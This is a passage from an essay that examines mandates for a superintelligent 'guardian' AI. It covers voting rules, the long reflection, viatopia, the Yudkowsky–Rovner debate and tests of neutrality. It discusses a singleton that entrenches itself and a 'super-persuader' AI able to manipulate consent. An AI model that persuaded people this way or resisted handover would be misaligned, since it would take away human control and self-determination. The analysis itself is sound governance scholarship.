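- 45 want to fill it with digital minds. Their second choice is to settle it with biological humans only.
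- 35 want to leave it untouched. Their second choice is also human settlement.
- 20 want human settlement. Their second choice is to leave it untouched.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| The option with the most first choices wins | Digital minds, with 45 votes |
| The option that beats each of the others by majority vote wins | Human settlement, by 55 to 45 and by 65 to 35 |
| Everyone must agree | No decision, so the existing arrangement continues |
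| Each group controls a share in proportion to its numbers | 45% digital minds, 35% untouched, 20% human settlement |

Human settlement has the fewest supporters, but it wins the majority votes because each of the other two groups prefers it to its own last choice.

Requiring unanimity protects people from having others' plans forced on them, but it gives the most power to anyone who likes things as they are. If the guardian stays until everyone agrees on what should replace it, a single voter can keep it in place.

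Dividing the galaxy looks fairer because each group can do what it likes with its own part, but the 35 who wanted it untouched lose most of what they cared about once the others settle the remaining 65%. The settlers would also need a way to stop digital minds that copy themselves quickly from crossing the borders, and someone would have to decide how large each share should be. Equal shares per person would leave existing property claims out of account, while shares based on wealth would give the most to whoever had grown richest during the wait.

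Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition instead takes account of how strongly and clearly people want something, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He also wanted it to be easier to block agreement than to create it, so the 35 voters in the example who want the galaxy left alone might block both kinds of settlement if they cared enough. These rules protect minorities with much at stake, but they may also favour fanatics, whose preferences are often stronger and clearer than those of people who see several sides of a question. Yudkowsky hoped to reduce this danger by asking what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

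### The long reflection

The long reflection, an idea associated mainly with Ord and MacAskill, is the fullest account of a period in which people could think for longer before they choose. In Ord's strategy for humanity, people first reach existential security, then reflect on what is worth doing, and only then try to achieve their potential.

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker quotes MacAskill's suggestion that the second phase might involve 10 billion people, with far more knowledge and technology than we have, debating what is of value for 10,000 years before they settle the stars or commit civilisation to one path. Proposed lengths for this phase range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years, both quoted by Hanson (2021) in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*.

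The main argument for waiting is that people have often been confident in moral views that were terribly wrong. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who was brilliant and took ethics seriously, yet defended slavery. We probably hold some beliefs that will look as bad to our descendants, and spreading them across the galaxy would be much worse than holding them on one planet.

Ord acknowledges that entire galaxies move beyond our reach every year we wait, but says that the relative loss each year is small. But if the number of deaths a year stayed at its present level, 620 billion people would die during a reflection of 10,000 years. The long reflection therefore needs something like a health clause even more than Goertzel's Nanny does.

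Stocker objects that humanity could not reach the long reflection without first making the decisions that the reflection is meant to examine. Ending the danger of nuclear war might require a world government. Reflecting well might require people to enhance their own intelligence, and they might not sacrifice so much for the result unless they could live long enough to see it. But whether to make these changes is among the main questions people would be reflecting on. A health clause has the same defect, because it makes the wait tolerable by deciding in advance that people should live much longer.

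Stocker also expects people to break the agreement. If the first group to explore the galaxy stands to gain enormously, it has a reason to leave before everyone else has finished thinking. Others who expect this have a reason to leave even sooner. A guardian could stop them, so the objection is much weaker against a long reflection under a guardian. But Stocker thinks that only authoritarian institutions could hold people back, and the guardian would be one.

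The reflection might not have to be long. Stocker cites an estimate that all the thinking humans have ever done amounts to about 10^36 operations. A planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 operations a second, a million times that total. Such a machine might finish moral philosophy in days if the work were only a matter of computing, but Stocker doubts that it is. He thinks great works depend on the circumstances of their authors, as Thucydides's history did on the war he lived through. People would also have to build the machine safely, which could take as long as the reflection it was supposed to replace.

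Even unlimited thought might not produce agreement. Stocker draws on Berlin's view that some real goods are incompatible, and concludes that there may be no single answer to find. This is a strong objection to the hope that everyone will converge on one purpose for civilisation, but a weaker one to a more modest purpose, since people could discover that a practice was cruel, or that a plan rested on a factual error, without agreeing on an ideal. They might also conclude that different societies should go different ways.

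### Hanson's objection

Hanson mainly objects that the world would have to barely change while people reflected. Many small choices are correlated, and within a few decades they can add up to changes so broad that they would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. He thinks this control would deserve the name "world government".

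He also worries that it would never end. People would get used to a static world in which everyone discussed values, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal. Bostrom lists similar dangers in pausing AI development. A temporary halt could become a permanent ban, and the apparatus built to enforce it could push the world toward totalitarianism.

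One reply is that the reflection need only forbid changes that nobody could reverse even in principle, such as extinction. Cities, customs and economies could change as they always have. But it is hard to decide which changes count as irreversible. If a change counts as reversible no matter how difficult it would be to undo, hardly anything short of extinction is irreversible. If difficulty matters, much of ordinary history is irreversible, and preventing such changes would again require Hanson's stifling government.

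Another reply is to lock away only the most dangerous technologies and let people unlock each one by a two-thirds vote. This would leave most of life alone and prevent a tiny group from having a veto, though a third of voters could still block a technology forever. It would require surveillance, but not control over every slow change in society.

Defenders can also argue that the alternatives are worse, because unchecked competition may lead to a future that nobody chose and few people want. How convincing this argument is depends partly on one's values. Hanson has written about a future in which copied human minds compete in a fast-growing economy, and he finds much to value in it. Someone who finds that future horrible has a stronger reason to accept tight control to avoid it.

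A guardian with a minimal mandate would escape much of Hanson's criticism, because it would not try to stop ordinary change. But for the same reason, it would not keep the large choices open. During 200 years of non-interference, languages and religions would die out, new industries would make old ways of life impractical, and people would grow up with values shaped by these changes. Voters at the handover could choose only among the remaining options, and they would judge those options by the values they had grown up with.

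### Viatopia

MacAskill has since proposed a broader idea, viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as a stage at which society is already heading for one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. The long reflection is one version, but a viatopia doesn't require the world to stand still. MacAskill compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know their destination but can still see that they should climb to higher ground and look around.

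MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which aims at a known ideal, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, as Popper recommended. He thinks Popper's method won't be enough when superintelligence arrives, because many huge problems will come at once and people will need a way to set priorities. They will have to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure disease or slow it down to become wiser and safer.

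To describe a good intermediate state, he adapts Rawls's idea of primary goods, the things rational people want whatever else they want. In his provisional list, a society's primary goods might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war, and very low levels of catastrophic risk. The list also includes conditions that would help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and letting better arguments win over time.

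This list is a more informative condition for handover than a date, because it describes what people would need to choose well. But a guardian that only prevented extinction and rivals would provide little on the list beyond low catastrophic risk. Humans might take a very long time to achieve the rest by themselves, and a guardian that had to help them would be running schools, economies and public debates. It would also have to judge which arguments were better, and people who disagreed with its judgement might never qualify to replace it.

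The list contains a tension too. MacAskill wants a wide range of futures to stay possible, but he also wants enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the structures that keep them possible. That stability would protect the structures from later generations who wanted something else.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected to the idea of a society ever settling on a final destination. A vision that seems grand to a society might really be narrow, the reader argued, so perhaps the society should keep improving and treat every answer as provisional. This would guard against a confident mistake. But if nobody may ever take an irreversible step, people who want to settle distant galaxies or merge their minds permanently will wait forever, which is the outcome Hanson feared.

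### Choosing who chooses

Yudkowsky has remarked that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. Whoever drafts a clause to do this has to choose a date, a set of voters and a voting rule, and each choice can change the result. Drafters who gave copies of minds a vote, or required unanimity, would bear some responsibility for what followed.

The remark does not show that handing over a decision is the same as making it. Parents who let their daughter choose her own career have made a decision, and their choice of school has influenced her, but they have not chosen her career. Similarly, a drafter who lets 8 billion voters decide what to do with the galaxy leaves far more open than one who orders a machine to fill it with digital minds.

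The drafters could leave even more open by letting the recipients change the rule. Yudkowsky built something like this into coherent extrapolated volition, which could rewrite or even replace itself if humanity's extrapolated wishes favoured that. But people need a first rule to choose a second. In the galaxy example, suppose the 100 voters first decide by majority whether to count only first choices or to compare the options in pairs. The 45 who want digital minds will vote to count first choices, because their option would then win. The other 55 prefer human settlement to digital minds, so they will vote for pairwise comparison, and human settlement will win. If the first rule had required unanimity, the voters could not have agreed on how to count, and they would never have reached the question of the galaxy.

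A right to reopen the question, say every 50 years, would make the first rule less important, because later voters could correct a bad result. They could change decisions about taxes, laws and most uses of land, but they could not recall self-copying probes that had left for other galaxies decades earlier.

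## Testing a mandate for neutrality

A drafter can look for contested values in a mandate by asking four questions about each clause:

1. What reason supports it?
2. Who would reject that reason?
3. Whom does the clause burden?
4. Can people undo it later?

The first two questions test neutrality of justification, and the third tests neutrality of effect. The fourth tests how much harm a mistake would do. A speed limit does fairly well because it is meant to reduce deaths, hardly anyone rejects that reason, the burden falls mostly on people in a hurry, and parliament can repeal it next year. A state religion in a constitution that nobody can amend does badly on all four.

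Unequal burdens alone don't make a clause unacceptable, since Nozick showed that a good independent reason can justify them. The worst clauses rest on a disputed reason and have a result that nobody can reverse.

### Goertzel's seven clauses

Goertzel hoped the Nanny would help people create a Singularity "according to our values". He didn't say whose values he meant, but the test reveals some of them.

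| Clause | Reason for it | Who would reject the reason | Who bears the burden | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid changing its goals | The designers chose the right goals | Anyone who disagrees with one of the goals | Later generations with different values | Not while the Nanny rules |
| Avoid rapid gains in intelligence | A predictable Nanny is safer than a cleverer one | People who would trust a wiser ruler more | Patients whom only a cleverer Nanny could cure | Yes, but too late for those patients |
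| Hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | A more intelligent AI should rule | Terrans, and anyone who thinks people should rule themselves | People who want human government | Probably not, because the successor would be stronger still |
| Help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity | Long life and plenty are good | People who value a natural death or a simple life | Communities built around those values | A person can refuse a cure, but a society cannot easily go back |
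| Prevent technologies that threaten its other goals | Those goals matter more than the technologies | Anyone who rejects one of those goals | Inventors, Cosmists and Cyborgists | Only after the handover, if the successor agrees |
| Avoid what a strong majority would oppose | Widespread opposition is a reason to stop | People who think rights or divine law outrank opinion | Minorities too small to block anything | It depends on the action |
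| Stay open to suggestions from thoughtful humans | Thoughtful people notice mistakes | People who think everyone's objections should count | People whom the Nanny considers thoughtless | Only if the Nanny accepts advice to listen more widely |

The bans on changing goals and on threatening technologies are as partisan as the welfare clause, although they look like engineering precautions. The first protects a bad goal as firmly as a good one. The second has no independent justification, so it is only as neutral as the goals it protects.

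The majority clause counts objections without weighing them. Suppose the Nanny wants to build housing on a hill that 3% of the population holds sacred, and nobody else minds. No strong majority objects, so the clause lets the Nanny build. Patten thinks policies that stop people from fulfilling religious commitments are especially harmful and need a compelling reason, but the Nanny has no instruction to look for one.

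### A mandate with three clauses

A minimal mandate avoids many of these disputes. Suppose it requires the guardian to prevent human extinction, prevent a rival superintelligence, and stop when humans vote to end its rule.

| Clause | Reason for it | Who would reject the reason | Who bears the burden | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent human extinction | Human survival outweighs the activities that threaten it | Some Cosmists, and people who think a world without humans would contain less suffering | Researchers whose work exceeds the permitted risk | Yes, since humanity could still choose to die out later |
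| Prevent a rival superintelligence | One guardian is safer than several competing AIs | People who fear a monopoly more than competition | Cosmists, Cyborgists, and patients whom a friendly superintelligence could have cured | Only by ending the mandate |
| End when humans vote to end it | A majority may decide for everyone | People who think rights, experts or God should decide | The losing side, children and future people | A vote to continue, yes, but perhaps not a vote to end |

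The extinction clause does best because it leaves the choice open. If humanity survives and later decides that it should have died out, it can still do so, but it cannot come back from extinction. This won't satisfy someone who thinks humans cause terrible suffering, because the suffering in the meantime can't be undone. The clause also needs a risk threshold, and people who agree that humanity should survive may disagree about where to set it.

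The rival clause does much worse. Part of the dispute is factual, since evidence could in principle show whether one superintelligence is safer than several. But even conclusive evidence would not satisfy Cosmists, who want what the clause forbids.

Under the vote clause, people who choose to keep the guardian can change their minds at the next vote. But if they end its rule, they may not get another vote, because someone could launch a hostile superintelligence a week later.

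Voters also have to be able to make up their own minds. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. They argue that if such systems existed, a person's consent would no longer be enough to justify many transactions, and they suggest counting it as valid only if the person had a qualified AI adviser. But under the stripped mandate, an adviser clever enough to see through the guardian's arguments might count as a rival, in which case the guardian would have to supply the advisers for a vote on its own dismissal.

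Finally, a world government might ban the vote. If the guardian does nothing, the mandate's third clause becomes worthless. If it protects free elections, the mandate gains a fourth clause, which favours democracy over monarchy and theocracy and requires the guardian to decide which elections are free.

### The libertarian's objection

A designer could leave out the vote and have the guardian protect everyone's rights. Christian Rovner defended something like this in a 2004 exchange with Yudkowsky, printed with the proposal for coherent extrapolated volition. Rovner was uncomfortable that the proposal might let a majority coerce individuals. Yudkowsky asked whether Rovner would want a minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him if he didn't share that idea. Rovner answered that the minority would have power only over themselves. He said he did not impose his libertarianism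 on others, because libertarianism is about not imposing your will on others.

Yudkowsky told Rovner to go one step further and refuse to impose libertarianism on humankind. Rovner asked whether imposing it meant rewiring people's minds or forcing them to live in a society where they couldn't impose on one another. Yudkowsky replied, "Making the choice for libertarianism for humanity." Rovner said he thought he understood, but it still felt uncomfortable.

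Rovner's position is harder to maintain when people disagree about what belongs to whom. Suppose 1,000 farmers share a river, and 990 want to limit how much water anyone may pump. If each farmer owns the water that crosses his land, the limit coerces the ten who refuse. If the river belongs to everyone, the ten impose on the other 990 by pumping it dry. A guardian that protects rights has to decide for all 1,000 farmers who owns the water before it can tell who is imposing on whom.

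Yudkowsky was unsure whether libertarianism was correct, and he conceded that if it is, he was wrong to design a system that allows coercion. He started with a collective procedure because people could later use it to adopt individual rights, whereas they could not switch to a collective procedure from a fixed order of rights. If the reverse had been true, he said, he would have started with individual rights.

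This argument is about which mistake people can correct. Let *p* be the probability that a permanent order of individual rights would be best, and *s* the probability that a collective procedure would adopt that order if it were best. Assume that the procedure makes no mistake if a collective order is best. Then starting with a collective procedure leads to a permanent mistake with probability *p*(1 − *s*), and starting with fixed rights leads to one with probability 1 − *p*.

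| Confidence in individual rights (*p*) | Trust in the collective procedure (*s*) | Risk of starting collectively | Risk of starting with fixed rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 10% | 50% |
| 90% | 40% | 54% | 10% |

Someone as unsure as Yudkowsky should start collectively, but someone who is nearly certain about rights and distrusts majorities should not, even if the hatch does open only one way. The calculation also treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Rovner might disagree if one of them could let a majority torture people.

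### Whether the hatch opens only one way

People who start with individual rights can still build collective institutions by agreement. If 990 of 1,000 farmers sign a contract to limit pumping, the limit binds those who signed. It cannot bind the ten who refused, and the signers may have trouble binding their own children. Starting with individual rights therefore rules out only a collective order that includes people who object to it.

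Designers could make a rights order more open to change by letting a very large majority amend the rights. In Germany, a two-thirds majority in each chamber can change most of the constitution, but nobody may abolish the principle of human dignity. A rights order with an amendment rule is partly collective, so Yudkowsky could say it supports his argument. But it also shows that a designer can give individuals strong protection at the start without making every detail permanent.

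The other half of the claim is weaker, because a collective procedure can also prevent its decisions from being reversed. A majority could take away a minority's votes. Yudkowsky expected humanity to adopt a bill of rights, and he thought it might bind every later system, "even if we change our minds later". Such a bill would be permanent, though humanity would have chosen it rather than the programmers.

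He found another problem with his own proposal. A rule that requires compromise is almost impossible to remove if removing it also requires compromise. So two days after he thought he had finished, he added that the winners might need to rewrite the starting procedure entirely if their win was strong enough. This makes mistakes in the procedure easier to correct, but it also makes it easier for a temporary majority to entrench itself.

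A minimal mandate with a vote clause partly escapes the dilemma. While the guardian is in charge, countries can adopt libertarian or collective institutions and switch between them, and after it leaves, humans can choose any order they like. The Gatekeeper has no handover, so it cannot be reversed. But even a mandate with a vote clause forbids an option that Yudkowsky wanted to keep available, a superintelligence that carries out humanity's extrapolated wishes. Such a system would be a rival to the guardian, so people would have to dismiss the guardian before trying it, and then build it without protection.

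### Raz's doubts and Patten's defence

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz questioned whether a government should aim at neutrality at all. Many liberals give autonomy as a reason for neutrality. Raz also valued autonomy, but thought it valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. A government that cares about autonomy may therefore encourage worthwhile ways of life and discourage repugnant ones.

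Raz also had a theory of authority that doesn't depend on neutrality. As Rost explains it, an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People have strong reasons not to release plagues, so a guardian that helps them avoid doing so could be legitimate even if it favoured some ways of life. But Raz limited this justification to authorities whose performance people can judge for themselves, and a record of preventing rare catastrophes is very hard to judge.

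Patten accepts that neutrality must sometimes give way to other values. He treats it as a weighty reason, and he thinks a government treats people unjustly if it disfavours their way of life without taking that reason seriously. His test compares what a government does to different groups. If it taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in a rival way of life at 25%, it treats the two groups unequally, even if it has no prejudice and the tax changes nobody's behaviour.

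By this standard, preventing extinction looks fairly neutral. Patten gives the example of a city fire service, which would put out a fire at a synagogue or at any other group's building. Similarly, a guardian that stops a plague gives nearly everyone the same kind of help.

The ban on rivals is more like the higher tax, because it burdens something that only some people want. A defender could reply that the ban applies to everybody. Patten considers a similar defence of a town that spends public money on a lacrosse stadium but nothing on other interests. Anyone may take up lacrosse, so in one sense the town treats everyone alike. Patten answers that people have an interest in pursuing the aims they actually have. Likewise, a Cosmist could stop wanting a machine successor, but the ban still blocks what he wants now.

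Patten's exception for views hostile to other people's self-determination would cover a Cosmist willing to let machines exterminate people against their will. A Cosmist who wants to persuade humanity to give way to machines peacefully has a much better claim to equal treatment. De Garis describes Cosmism as a religion, and Patten would restrict religious commitments only when doing so is the least burdensome way to achieve a compelling goal. A temporary ban, with a procedure for approving safe projects, could meet that standard more easily than a permanent one.

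Patten describes a state that citizens can usually replace. If a guardian decides for itself which reasons are compelling, it may treat everyone equally and still dominate them.

### Agreement from many outlooks

A defender can give up on perfect neutrality and look for protections that many outlooks support. International law is some evidence that such protections exist. Bostrom and colleagues cite human rights treaties that nearly every state has ratified, although China has not ratified the covenant on civil and political rights and the United States has not ratified the one on economic, social and cultural rights. They also cite *jus cogens*, or compelling law, the principle that no state may set aside certain norms. Lawyers dispute how far it extends but generally agree that it forbids slavery, torture and genocide.

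This is good evidence that states with very different official beliefs can accept the same prohibitions, but weak evidence that they would accept a machine to enforce them. Many governments that reject torture would also reject foreign inspectors in their prisons. It also doesn't support the stripped mandate in particular, because the agreed list includes torture, which the mandate allows in the private data centre case, and doesn't cover rival superintelligences.

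Preventing dangerous superintelligence has some public support. Rost reports that more than 133,000 people have signed a statement calling for international action against its uncontrolled development. They are about 0.002% of the world's population, and they chose to sign, so they may not be typical. Many would presumably object to a guardian, because it would also be a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky suggested a way to look for agreement without a treaty or a poll. He imagined members of al-Qaeda programming a superintelligence, cautious enough to fear that they might be wrong, and asked what advice he would give them. They would ignore anything that depended on his own beliefs, just as he would ignore an instruction to implement the Qur'an. He then tried to follow the advice himself. The exercise helps catch clauses that simply favour their author. But Yudkowsky imagined both sides of the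 conversation, and he ended up with the proposal he already preferred.

### The vector-field method

Bostrom and colleagues wanted policy advice that would be useful to people with many different values. They asked how the arrival of superintelligence should change whatever policy a person already supports, rather than looking for one policy that everyone would support. If someone gives economic equality an importance of *X* today, and superintelligence brings special circumstances *Y*, they should then give it an importance of *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*). The method works if *f* is fairly simple, for example if it adds the same amount to everyone's starting point. If every ideology needs its own answer, *f* is only a list of those answers and the method adds nothing. The method is called a "vector field" approach, after a map of arrows that show which way to move from each starting point.

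The method works especially well for generosity. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of output could give everyone $40,000 a year. A person who cares only slightly about poverty would have nearly as much reason to support the payments as one who cares a great deal, because they would cost so little.

The authors restrict this argument to values that people oppose mainly because of their cost. It doesn't cover the ban on rivals, because Cosmists would object to the ban even if it cost nothing.

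They also recommend "conditional stabilization", which comes closer to a guardian. If the world would otherwise suffer a catastrophic failure of coordination, somebody should be able to stabilise it in time, perhaps by creating a singleton or a system of intensive global surveillance. This is a reason to have that option ready, but not to use it unless the danger is real.

People whose views shift in the same direction may still disagree. Suppose a libertarian rates the importance of global policing at 1 out of 10 and a socialist rates it at 6. Both learn that anyone may soon be able to build a doomsday device, and each adds 3 points. If a guardian is worth having only at a rating of 7 or above, the socialist, now at 9, supports one, and the libertarian, now at 4, still opposes it. A third person might lower her rating, because the same technology would make a bad world government impossible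 to overthrow.

The authors also exclude some shared directions. If superintelligence gave every country a stronger reason to attack its neighbours, "attack more" would be a general pattern, but nobody would want everyone to follow it. The authors call their method only "somewhat neutral", and they apply it to views common among influential actors. A drafter who used it to justify a guardian would also have to consider people with unusual views and no influence, because they would live under the guardian too.

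### Approximate neutrality in language models

The most explicit case for settling for approximate neutrality concerns chatbots. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI system cannot avoid taking political positions, because a moderate answer is itself a position and silence favours whichever side is already stronger. It also argues that nobody can fully verify neutrality, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hard to see. The paper nevertheless adopts Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and proposes eight ways to get closer to it, each with a drawback.

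Some of these carry over to a guardian better than others:

| Technique | In a chatbot | In a guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | It declines to answer | It declines to intervene, which favours whoever is stronger |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | It can publish every view but has to act on one |
| Uniform neutrality | It gives similar answers whoever is asking | It applies the same risk limit to every country's laboratories |
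| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model that shares their outlook | It could vary local rules, but not the ban on rivals |
| Transparency | It labels its bias | It publishes the values behind its rules |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many models give different answers | A singleton rules this out |

Uniform neutrality would be valuable in a guardian, and people could partly check for it. If the guardian closed a laboratory in Lagos but left an equally risky one open in Boston, it would need to justify the difference. But a rule can apply uniformly and still favor one side, as the ban on rivals does.

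Fisher and colleagues show that the impossibility of perfect neutrality doesn't justify ignoring large biases, but their argument doesn't establish that an approximation good enough for a chatbot is good enough for a world ruler. A user who dislikes a chatbot's politics can stop using it or switch to another. People under a guardian could do neither, so the same degree of bias would do far more harm.

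### Hidden and declared values

A value is hidden if a clause depends on it but the mandate doesn't state it. Goertzel's instruction to hand over control to a more intelligent AI depends on the view that greater intelligence is a reason to rule, which he never defends. Patten's theory states the value it depends on, which is the fair opportunity to pursue one's own idea of a good life. That value is also contested, but critics can challenge it directly because it is stated.

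Drafters can also hide their values in how they choose between designs. If they can predict where each version of a mandate would lead, they can keep rewriting it until they like the result. Yudkowsky compared this to gerrymandering. He would have allowed programmers three tries, which he calculated as log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. Sixteen tries would give them 4 bits. The final text might still look impartial, so the drafters would also have to publish the versions they rejected.

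A declared value can still do harm. Fisher and colleagues warn that biased content can do harm even after a system has labelled it. Declaring a guardian's values is mostly useful before anyone switches the guardian on, while people can still reject or change its mandate, and afterward it helps only if they can vote.

The stripped mandate could list its values in three sentences. The first would be that human survival matters more than anyone's wish to see humanity replaced. The second would be that safety under one guardian matters more than the freedom to build or become something stronger. The third would be that a majority may decide when this arrangement ends. Many people could accept the first and reject the second, and they would know which clause to oppose.
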